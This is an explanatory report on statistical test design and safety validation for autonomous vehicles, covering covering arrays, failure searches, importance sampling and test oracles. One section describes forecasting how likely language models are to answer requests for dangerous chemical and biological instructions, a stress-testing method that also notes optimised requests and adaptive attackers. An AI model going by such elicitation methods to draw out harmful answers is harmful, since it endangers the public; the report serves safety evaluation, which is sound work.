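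One of the 15 tests is then certain to use a speed between 17 and 18 km/h, where the four fixed speeds in the shuttle's table would miss a fault. Fifteen speeds chosen independently at random would include one in that range only 64% of the time. But if the fault occurs only when rainfall is also between 30 and 33 millimetres an hour, the Latin hypercube has only a one in 15 chance of including a test that meets both conditions.

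An unlucky shuffle could also match low speeds with light rain and high speeds with heavy rain, leaving most combinations untried. Other space-filling designs prevent this by spreading the tests across combinations of all the factors. For example, testers can choose the arrangement in which the two closest tests are as far apart as possible.

Such designs let testers predict results between tested points if similar conditions produce similar responses. Suppose a change of 1 km/h never alters the shuttle's final distance from the pedestrian by more than 0.3 metres. If the shuttle stops 0.9 metres short in one run, it would also stop in time at any speed within 3 km/h of the one tested. This becomes much harder with more factors. If each test covers conditions within a tenth of each factor's range, covering every possible condition takes at least 5³, or 125, tests for three factors and 5¹⁰,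 or almost ten million, for ten.

| Design | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Covering array | Does any combination of up to t listed levels cause a failure? | Failures need no more than t factors, and each level represents its whole range |
| Fractional factorial | How much does each factor change the response? | Effects of larger groups of factors are negligible |
| Latin hypercube | What is the average response over the whole range? | It gains most over random tests when factors act separately |
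| Other space-filling designs | What would happen between the tested points? | Similar conditions produce similar responses |

### Choosing factors and levels

NIST advises testers to divide a factor's range into parts within which the software should behave the same way. They then test each boundary and the values just either side of it, where programmers often make mistakes. If the shuttle's software slows down when rainfall exceeds 4 millimetres an hour, testers would try 3.9, 4 and 4.1. A learned camera system has no such written threshold, so testers have to guess where its behaviour might change.

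Every extra level adds tests. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives a 13-test array that covers all triples of ten two-level factors. With four levels per factor, NIST's example uses 151 tests, and eight levels would require at least 512. To avoid adding tests, testers can treat the four shuttle speeds as bands and pick a new speed within the band for each test. The array would still cover every triple of bands, and about ten of its 151 tests would fall between 17 and 18 km/h.

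Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy rain on a dry road. Testers should not just delete the tests that contain them, because one of those tests may be the only one that covers some other pair. In a NIST example, two of ten tests for software on several operating systems called for a browser that did not exist on the system being tested. Deleting both would have removed the only test of Linux with a newer internet protocol. When NIST instead gave its array-building program a rule excluding such combinations, the program covered all the possible pairs in nine tests. Testers also need to check that a combination is impossible before excluding it. Heavy rain on an icy road, for example, can occur during freezing rain.

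No test design can make up for a missing factor. If the shuttle fails to recognise people under umbrellas and nobody in the tests carries one, it could pass all 1,048,576 combinations in the table. According to the Department of Defense, adequate coverage is harder to achieve when relevant conditions are not identified early, or when factors are defined too broadly or too narrowly. NIST describes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. An array of strength 4 would have included that combination only if someone had listed all four factors.

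Testers can sometimes detect a missing factor when repeated runs of one test point give different results. They should also run the tests in random order. If all the dry runs took place in the morning and all the wet ones in the afternoon, the effect of low afternoon sun could be mistaken for an effect of rain.

### Can these designs cope with sudden changes?

Sparrow and colleagues objected that autonomous systems respond in ways too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. This is a serious problem for fractional factorial and space-filling designs, which rely on simple or smooth responses. A covering array can catch a sudden change that depends on a few listed levels. For example, an array that includes dusk with dirty lenses can reveal a longer delay there, whether the delay rises gradually or jumps from 0.2 seconds to one. But it can miss a change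 that occurs within a level or depends on more factors than the array's strength. If one exact combination of all ten levels causes a failure, 151 tests have about a one in 7,000 chance of including it.

The objection is therefore right that no array is certain to reveal every defect, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states. The paper also reports that in several studies, tests covering combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. Those results give testers a good reason to use arrays, but the reason is weaker for a system with learned components.

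Testers can rely less on any one design's assumptions by working in stages. The Department of Defense recommends starting with small, focused experiments and using sequential designs, in which early results help determine later tests. The shuttle's testers might begin with a 32-run factorial design that measures delays. If four factors appeared to matter, they could then run all 256 combinations of those four at four levels each, varying the other six at random. The two stages would take about 14 days of live testing. If the first stage left two effects aliased, the testers could add runs to separate them, as in the example with the passenger load.

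For covering arrays, NIST suggests starting with pairs and raising the strength until a round of tests finds no new failures, then optionally trying one strength higher as a check. In the web server data, no failures needed exactly five factors, but 4% needed six. A team that found nothing new at strength 5 and skipped the check could have missed those failures.

Staged testing still depends on the early tests revealing something to follow up. If the shuttle's detection delay begins to rise at 16 km/h and becomes dangerous at 17, a test at 16.5 would give the team a reason to look more closely. If its camera software detects pedestrians normally up to 16.9 and misses them completely at 17, the same test would show nothing wrong.

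## How are tests chosen to find failures and estimate how often they occur?

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw test points at random from the operational profile, run them, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true failure rate p is small, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by p) is close to 1/√(np) after n runs. To reduce it to 10%, testers need about 100/p runs, in which they can expect about 100 failures.

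At the shuttle's illustrative rate of one failure in 10,000, that means a million runs. These would take one day in simulation at a million runs a day, or 137 years in live testing at 20 runs a day. Rarer failures take more runs to measure, so if the shuttle failed once in a million approaches, the testers would need 100 million runs.

Random runs are also a poor way to find faults, so engineers who want failures to study can search for them instead.

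### Searching for failures

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing, because a plain "pass" doesn't help choose the next run. For the shuttle, the score could be the smallest gap between the vehicle and the pedestrian.

Suppose the testers begin with 20 simulated runs at various shuttle speeds, pedestrian speeds and stepping-out distances. Most runs leave a gap of over 3 metres between the shuttle and the pedestrian. One with the shuttle at 20 km/h leaves 1.4 metres, and another with a running pedestrian leaves 1.1. The program keeps these two, combines their settings, changes the values slightly and runs the new versions. If a run with both the shuttle at 20 km/h and a running pedestrian leaves only 0.6 metres, the program bases the next batch on that run. It repeats this until the shuttle hits the pedestrian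 or the time runs out.

This is a genetic algorithm. Simulated annealing, another common method, changes one set of conditions at a time and sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used a version of simulated annealing to test Baidu's Apollo driving software in scenarios reconstructed from real Chinese crashes. This version covered about 97% of the crash scenarios and did substantially better than random testing or a genetic algorithm on dangerous scenarios overall.

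Searches like these work best when the score worsens gradually as the tests get closer to a failure. If the camera software suddenly stops detecting people at a certain speed, the gap measured at nearby speeds doesn't show that a failure is close, and the search finds the fault only by luck.

A search scored only on the gap may also produce unlikely behavior, such as a pedestrian who sprints, freezes, turns back and sprints again. Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning program controls the surroundings step by step. It receives a reward when the system fails and a penalty for each unlikely event, based on the logarithm of the event's probability. Suppose one failure needs three independent events with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, and another needs a single event with a chance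 of 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, the first failure's penalty is 1 + 1.3 + 1.7 = 4 and the second's is 3, so the program gets a higher score for the second failure, which is ten times as likely.

Such programs can be hard to train because failures are rare. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a neural network that controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated driverless car. Each vehicle could take any of 33 actions every tenth of a second, and the network earned a reward only for a crash. It made no progress with ordinary training, but learned to cause crashes after the researchers discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was near.

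### Predicting results and finding the boundary

A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that predicts a test's score from its conditions. Testers fit it to earlier runs and use it to decide which new runs to simulate. Suppose the shuttle fails whenever the gap is under 1 metre. Testers can skip a run if the surrogate predicts a gap of 3 metres, give or take 0.8, but they need to simulate it if the prediction is 1.4 metres with the same margin.

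A prediction can save testers a run only if it uses information available before that run. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, used 6,122 tests to predict whether a simulated car would drift out of its lane. Predictions were best when they combined the shape of the road with data on how the car drove. But the driving data exist only once a test has started, so the combined predictions cannot save testers the first run. They could be more useful after a software update, if data from the old version still describe the new one. Half of the selected tests were failures, so accuracy would probably differ in ordinary use, where failures are rare.

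Testers sometimes want to map where the system is safe, and the most informative tests for this lie near the boundary between passing and failing. If only one factor varies, such as speed, they can find the boundary quickly. If the shuttle passes at 10 km/h and fails at 25, testers can try 17.5 and then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Eight tests locate the boundary to within 0.06 km/h, provided there is only one boundary. If the shuttle fails only between 17 and 18 km/h, testers can't start this search because the shuttle passes at both 10 and 25.

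*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) handles several factors at once with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for every combination of the factors' values and how uncertain each prediction is. Its method, GUARD, chooses tests near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe results and where predictions are uncertain, and updates the model after each test. It then maps which regions are safe, unsafe or unknown. Comparing the maps for two versions of the software shows where a previously safe region has become unsafe. The maps still rely on nearby conditions giving similar results, although GUARD estimates from the data how near they must be.

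### Combining fast and detailed simulators

SimFusion, which Sorokin and colleagues released in November 2026, predicts whether a test would have the same verdict in a fast, simple simulator as in a slow, detailed one. This is a simpler task than a surrogate's, which is to predict how the whole driving system will behave. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier on the results. During a search, a genetic algorithm generates scenarios. Each scenario runs in the simple simulator if the classifier estimates at least about an 80% chance of agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise.

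The researchers tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a slower car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a motorway. They compared SimFusion with searches that used only the simple simulator, used only the detailed one, or used a surrogate to skip detailed runs when its prediction was clear. Each search ran for the same amount of time, and the researchers counted only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

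| Average confirmed failures per search | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also found more varied failures. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate found 164 failures on average, but these covered only 11% of the groups of similar failures, while SimFusion's covered 94%.

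Some of the benefit came just from using two simulators. In the lane-change scenario, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between them at random. That implies about 36 failures for the random version, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator found alone. The classifier also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. When the researchers spread that time over six searches, SimFusion still needed less time per failure than the surrogate.

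SimFusion's passes are less reliable than its failures. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed in the lane-change scenario. A team could use the failures SimFusion finds to repair the software, but it shouldn't treat the tests that passed as evidence of safety.

### Why the share of failures is not a failure rate

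In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of the tests in the detailed-only searches were failures, compared with 60% in the SimFusion searches, although the driving software was the same. Even among the six detailed-only searches, which differed only by chance, the share of failures ranged from 10% to 39%.

The share of runs that fail depends on how quickly a search finds dangerous conditions and how long it keeps testing them. Suppose a search for shuttle failures makes 200 runs without finding one, then reaches a range of conditions in which three runs in four fail. If it stops after 300 runs in total, it has found 75 failures, or 25%. If it continues in the same range to 1,000 runs, it has found 600, or 60%. Neither percentage measures how often the shuttle would meet those conditions on its route.

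Testers could correct for this if they knew the probability that the search would choose each test, but that is hard to calculate when every choice depends on earlier results. Importance sampling avoids the problem by setting the probabilities in advance.

### Estimating a rate from deliberately difficult tests

Let P(x) be the probability of conditions x in real service, and f(x) the chance that the system fails in them. The overall failure rate is

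p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Now suppose the testers draw conditions from a different distribution, q(x), which includes more of the dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

This is the average result of tests drawn from q, if each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) of a failure. The estimate from n runs is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

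where yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed.

As an example with invented figures, suppose 2% of the shuttle's approaches happen in heavy rain. The shuttle fails in one of every 250 of those approaches and one of every 49,000 in other weather. The overall failure rate is 0.02/250 + 0.98/49,000, or one in 10,000.

The testers make 100,000 runs, half of them in heavy rain. They can expect about 200 failures in heavy rain and one in other weather. The raw share of failures is 0.2%, which is twenty times too high because heavy rain is 25 times as common in the tests as in service. To correct for this, the testers weight each failure in heavy rain by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and the other failure by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimate is then (200 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96)/100,000, almost exactly one in 10,000.

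Including more heavy rain in the tests does not always make the estimate more precise. The table gives the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 10%.

| Share of runs in heavy rain (illustrative) | Weight of a failure in heavy rain | Weight of a failure in other weather | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in service | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| 22% | 0.09 | 1.26 | 324,000 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 424,000 |
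| 90% | 0.02 | 9.8 | 2 million |

If testers run 90% of the tests in heavy rain, their estimate is worse than if they had sampled at random from the profile. Only a few runs take place in other weather, and each failure there counts almost ten times, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one happens to occur. The best share, about 22%, cuts the work by only two-thirds because "heavy rain" is a broad condition. To save more, testers need a more precise idea of what causes the failures.

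### When the tests miss a danger

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure could occur in service. Suppose the testers run all 100,000 tests in heavy rain. They expect 400 failures, each with a weight of 0.02, for an estimate of 0.8 in 10,000. This is a fifth below the true rate of 1 in 10,000 because it leaves out failures in other weather. With 400 failures, the relative standard error is about 5%, so the estimate looks very precise, but its 95% range of 0.72 to 0.88 in 10,000 is well below the true rate.

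Adding a few runs in other weather satisfies the rule but barely helps. If 100 of the 100,000 runs take place there, the chance that at least one fails is 0.2%, so 99.8% of the time the testers get the same low estimate as before. If one does fail, its weight is 980 and the estimate jumps to about one in 100, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates would average out to the correct rate over many such experiments, but a team runs only one.

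The team cannot tell from the failures it finds whether it has missed others. A sensible precaution is to give every listed condition a reasonable share of the tests, including conditions the testers think are safe.

### Accelerated driving tests

A traffic test involves many small decisions by other drivers. Feng and colleagues let nearly all of the simulated drivers behave normally and changed the behaviour of one vehicle at selected moments. If a driver would normally cut in with a probability of one in 1,000 and the test raises that to one in ten, the cut-in gets a weight of 0.01, which is the normal probability divided by the test probability. The weight of a whole drive is the product of these ratios at every step. Changing many decisions would make the weights of different drives very uneven, so the researchers trained a neural network to decide when a change was worthwhile.

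In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about one in 300 of the accelerated tests, roughly 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the estimated rates of each type of crash matched those from 234 million ordinary simulated drives. The researchers needed an average of about 91,000 accelerated tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, compared with 190 million ordinary ones.

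They then put a real car running Autoware software on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision. They calculated that with ordinary traffic they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each.

One version of the training produced a weighted crash rate that was too low, even though crashes became much more frequent during training. In that version, new training data came from the environment the network was creating as it learned. The researchers avoided the problem by collecting the data under a fixed policy. A team that judged its tests by the number of crashes they produced might have chosen the faulty version.

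The method has since become part of a proposed independent safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error to the simulated traffic. At each step, a driver has some chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances until the crashes resembled real ones. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is a useful check, but the researchers adjusted the simulation to match real crashes, so it is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic in other respects.

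The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the test to Autoware.Universe, a newer version of the software. After about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a bug, which the developers then fixed, that could make the car freeze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a certain position. In addition, the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its software predicted that another car facing a red light would drive on.

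This system's crash rate is easy to estimate because it is so high. At three crashes per thousand miles, random sampling would need about 33,000 simulated miles to reach a relative standard error of 10%. At the human crash rate, it would need 33 million miles, so the acceleration matters much more. Liu and colleagues also gave the software the true positions of all nearby vehicles, so their crash rate excludes any crashes that failures of its cameras and other sensors would cause.

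### Choosing from recorded drives

A company with a large fleet can choose its tests from real journeys. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes how the driverless-car company Zoox might do this. The researchers trained a neural network on 14 million ten-second recordings by hiding parts of each scene and having the network fill them in. The network represents each scene as a list of 64 numbers. Similar scenes get similar numbers, so a program can sort them into groups. One group contained cars waiting to turn left while a pedestrian or cyclist blocked the way.

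They then trained a second part of the model to predict how likely each scene was to end in a collision when simulated again. Their sampling method, DICE, groups the scenes by similarity and difficulty and draws more often from the difficult groups.

To check it, they simulated 800,000 scenes and found 1,300 collisions. A random tenth of the scenes would contain about 130 collisions. Choosing only the scenes with the highest difficulty scores found collisions fastest, but it chose no scenes from 8% of the groups of similar scenes. DICE found collisions more slowly but represented every group well.

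Sampling from each group also lets testers estimate the total number of collisions. Suppose they simulate 1% of the scenes in an easy group and find two collisions, and 20% of those in a difficult group and find 200. Dividing each count by the share tested gives estimates of 200 and 1,000, for a total of 1,200. This is importance sampling applied to groups instead of single conditions, and it assumes that the scenes chosen from each group are typical of it. Picking only the hardest scenes breaks that assumption and leaves no clear way to estimate the total.

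The difficulty scores come from collisions that earlier software had in a particular simulator, so a new version may struggle with scenes that the old one handled easily. Farid and colleagues suggest retraining the scores on recent data, but the first tests of a major update would still rely on old scores. Keeping some tests in every group helps protect against this.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

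The methods above need at least some observed failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. A developer may test a language model on a thousand requests before releasing it to people who will send billions. The model might refuse every harmful request in the test and still answer one after release.

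A model can give different answers to the same request, so each request has some probability of producing the harmful answer, even if it is only one in a million. The researchers call this the elicitation probability. They can calculate it for a specified answer from the model's word-by-word probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

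They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose, for example, that the worst request in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests.

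| Number of requests (illustrative) | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect trouble soon after release or only at a much larger scale.

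Small risks can also add up over many requests, even if no single request is especially dangerous. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The largest group in these experiments had 500,000 requests, far fewer than the billions a widely used model receives, so a forecast for such a model has to extrapolate much further than the researchers could check. The method is also harder to apply to a shuttle, because its testers cannot calculate the chance of failure at a test point from the software alone and would have to estimate it by repeating the run many times.

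### Are the failures realistic?

A search can find failures that would never happen in real use. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three cars boxed in the test vehicle from different sides, almost as if they were cooperating. Jones and colleagues similarly note that optimising a request to a language model can reveal behaviour too rare to matter in practice. Such a failure may still be worth fixing if it exposes a fault that also affects ordinary situations, but it shouldn't raise the estimated failure rate by much. Importance sampling accounts for this by giving very unlikely events very small weights. However, the weights are only as accurate as the model of normal behaviour, and such models have the least data on strange events.

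Some crashes in generated tests are impossible to avoid. A shuttle at 20 km/h needs 5.1 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 2 metres ahead, it will hit them unless it can steer away, however good its software is. In their tests of individual driving skills, Liu and colleagues therefore calculate how hard a car would have to brake in each case and leave out the impossible ones. Autoware.Universe passed all 50 cases at crosswalks but hit a pedestrian in 26 of the 33 cases in which someone crossed elsewhere. Because the impossible cases had been left out, these collisions are much stronger evidence of a fault in the software.

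That rule could hide mistakes the shuttle makes before the danger appears. A careful driver slows down beside a row of parked vans, so that someone stepping out 2 metres ahead is less likely to be hit. If the shuttle approaches too fast and the testers discard the collision as unavoidable, they miss the earlier mistake. The full-lap tests are better suited to finding such mistakes because the vehicle chooses its own speed and position beforehand.

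Simulations based on recorded journeys start from real events but can become unrealistic as they run. If the new software brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the vehicle behind may follow its recorded path and hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their training data include some false collisions of this kind. Crash records mostly describe human mistakes, so they contain few examples of errors that are particular to software, such as mistaking a van's shadow for a wall.

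Language models can suggest situations that are missing from both the records and the testers' list. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model writes scenarios from a description of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, and a second model criticises them. A simulator runs the improved versions, and the program then either varies the most revealing ones or requests new ones. Given a description of the shuttle's town, such a program might suggest umbrellas and prams, which were missing from the original table. Testers can use a plausible scenario to look for faults straight away, but they need to find out how often it occurs before they can include it in an estimate.

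### Using an old profile in a new place

Every weight in these estimates depends on how often each condition occurs in service. Much of the data behind the Michigan simulations comes from road junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), an announcement from the research centre that helped to fund the work. Drivers in Phoenix or London may leave different gaps, cut in more often or respond differently to an amber light.

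If only how often each condition occurs changes, testers can reuse their old results. Suppose the shuttle moves to a town where heavy rain accompanies 6% of approaches instead of 2%. In the earlier example with 100,000 runs, the weight of a failure in heavy rain rises from 0.04 to 0.12, and the weight of one in other weather falls from 1.96 to 1.88. The same 201 failures now give an estimated failure rate of (200 × 0.12 + 1 × 1.88)/100,000, or about one in 3,900, more than twice the rate in the original town.

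This works only if the shuttle is just as likely to fail in a given condition as before. Rain classed as heavy may be more intense in the new town, or fall on cobbles that reflect the street lamps. The team can check by running a few hundred new tests in the conditions that contribute most to the estimate. For example, 300 new runs in heavy rain would produce about six failures if the shuttle now fails in one approach in 50, but only about one if it still fails in one in 250.

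People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where real requests differ from test requests, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. For ordinary users, they suggest building the test from past requests or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real requests arrive. A shuttle operator could similarly record the first weeks of service with a safety driver on board.

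If the new town has trams and the old one did not, the team has no results to reweight and has to test the shuttle around trams before it can estimate the risk.

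## How is it decided whether the system passed a test?

Every failure count so far depends on someone knowing which runs failed. A simulator produces only a log of positions, speeds and braking forces. The log becomes evidence about safety when an oracle uses it to decide whether the run passed.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether a response was correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a program that identifies leap years. Testers can check its answer for 1900 because they know the calendar rule. But nobody can specify a single correct speed for every moment of the shuttle's approach, because it could stop completely, or slow down early and roll past once the pedestrian has crossed, and both might be fine.

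### Collisions, needless stops and lucky passes

A program can detect a collision by checking whether the outlines of the shuttle and the pedestrian overlap. That check would pass a run in which the shuttle stopped for half a minute on an empty road, although a cyclist behind might have ridden into it. It would also pass one in which the shuttle never detected a running child and missed the child by a metre. Li and colleagues call such a lucky pass a false acceptance.

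Checking for more kinds of failure helps. *scenoRITA* (2021) uses five checks, based on grading rules from the developers of Baidu's Apollo: collisions, speeding, driving between lanes for too long, fast acceleration and hard braking. The hard-braking check would catch a needless emergency stop but not a needless gentle stop.

Even when a collision occurs, deciding whether the system passed requires a judgement about fault. In *AETHER* (2026), simulated cars drove among vehicles that followed recorded paths and could not react. Of the 200 vehicle collisions that were not the tested car's fault, 98% were rear-end. In only 6% of them had the tested car braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the previous two seconds, so sudden braking explains few. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs, while at-fault collisions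 hardly changed.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) assigns fault by fixed rules. A car is at fault if it drives into something ahead of it, but not if it was standing still when the collision happened. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against the car. Under a literal reading of that last rule, the shuttle would fail a run if someone looking at a phone walked into its side while it was parked.

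A false rejection, the opposite of a false acceptance, fails a system that behaved acceptably. Li and colleagues give the example of a car on a priority road that assumes drivers on side roads will obey their stop signs. If one of those drivers doesn't stop and causes a crash, the car's autopilot has not failed. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses models of a careful and competent driver from regulations to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones.

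The verdict then depends on the driver model. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the shuttle while it is travelling at 20 km/h. A model driver who reacts in half a second stops in 7.9 metres, so the collision was avoidable. One who takes a full second to react needs 10.7 metres, so the collision was unavoidable.

### Rules and formulas over time

A rule-based check compares recorded values with fixed limits. For example, the shuttle fails if it comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian while moving. Such checks take little effort to run and are repeatable, and an engineer can see exactly which limit the shuttle broke.

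Some requirements concern the order and duration of events. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020), in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, describe four kinds of condition:

- something bad never happens, such as speeding;
- something good eventually happens, such as reaching the destination;
- something is bad only if it lasts, such as driving on a lane line for more than three seconds;
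- events occur in a certain order, such as braking for two seconds before a collision.

Testers can write such conditions as formulas. Let P mean that a pedestrian has stepped onto the crossing and S that the shuttle is stationary. The formula

□(P → ◇≤3 S)

means that whenever P is true, S must become true within three seconds. The square stands for "always" and the diamond for "at some point". A shuttle that stops after 2.4 seconds passes with 0.6 seconds to spare, and a search for failures can use that margin as its score.

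The formula wrongly passes a shuttle that stops and then sets off again with the pedestrian still in front of it. It also wrongly fails a shuttle that is 200 metres away and does not need to stop yet. Testers would have to add that the shuttle must stay still until the crossing is clear, and that the rule applies only within a certain distance.

Different sets of reasonable rules can also give different results. Evans and colleagues used three existing sets of rules to rank 474 driving programs written by students, averaging each program's score over 30 runs. Two of the rankings agreed strongly with each other, but the third agreed only moderately with each of them.

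### Comparing related tests

Testers who don't know the right result for one run may still know how two runs should differ. For example, the shuttle should not go faster when they repeat a dry-weather approach in heavy rain. Checking for such a difference is called metamorphic testing, and the expected difference is a metamorphic relation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car should slow down when day changes to night.

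Some relations require two results to match. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring an exact match produces many false alarms, because an object's detected position can drift slightly between runs. Testers therefore need to allow a tolerance. A relation can also miss an error common to both runs. For example, if the relation only requires a shuttle to drive slower in rain, a shuttle that drives much too fast in dry weather and slightly less fast in rain would pass.

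In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into relations. Their program then edited real driving scenes, for example by adding a red light, and checked whether the speed and steering outputs of six driving models changed as expected. Fifteen licensed drivers judged 118 of the edited cases.

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw none |
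|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations gave the same verdict as the drivers in 66.2% of cases. They caught 61% of the responses the drivers considered violations and flagged 29% of those the drivers considered acceptable. In one missed case, the car slowed for an added red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. In one false alarm, a car kept its speed after the program added snow, and the drivers thought that was safe enough.

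The drivers are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement with one another was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Asking people

People can notice problems that nobody has written a rule for. Suppose the shuttle stops for an elderly man, then creeps forward at 2 km/h while he is still crossing. It may always keep the required distance from him, but a person watching would see that it was pressuring him to hurry.

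*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgements with the out-of-bounds check, a widely used rule that fails a simulated car if it leaves its lane. The paper gives two examples of runs that passed this check but looked unsafe. In one, the car ignored a speed bump and approached a row of posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it drove through a red light.

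Fifty people took part, 37 of them from computer science. They watched cars in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, on an ordinary screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the car from outside or from the driver's seat. In each view, participants saw one road with obstacles and one without. In some CARLA runs, they could also control the car's speed. They rated each run from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

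| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed or failed the lane check | Passes seemed safer | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Failed runs, with or without obstacles | Obstacles made them seem less safe | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Passed runs, with or without obstacles | No significant difference | 0.06 |
| Headset or ordinary screen | No significant difference | 0.16 |
| With or without control of the speed | Control made runs seem safer | 0.013 |

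The participants' ratings were broadly consistent with the lane check, but the ratings of passed and failed runs overlapped a lot. In a random pair of one passed run and one failed run, the passed run would have the higher rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The participants also considered leaving the lane much worse when there was something to hit, while the result of the check is the same either way.

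The smallest p-values overstate the certainty, because the statistical test treats all ratings as independent although each person gave several. The effect of speed control is also hard to interpret. Participants who could slow the car may have felt safer because they were in charge, or because they made it drive more safely. All of these ratings measure how safe a run seemed, so a passenger who never noticed the child behind the van might give a near miss a 5.

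### Asking an AI model

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge a recording in place of a person. Suppose the shuttle crosses a lane line to give a wobbling cyclist more room. The shuttle would fail under a rule against crossing lane lines, but the model could recognise why it crossed.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, show how often rules go wrong in such situations. They collected clips of human driving that scored poorly on a standard set of rules and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. Of 33,577 two-second clips, people judged only 15.3% to be failures. The researchers then tested several judges on 1,083 clips, of which 23.3% were failures. Each judge scored clips from 0 to 1, and a clip passed if its score exceeded a cut-off.

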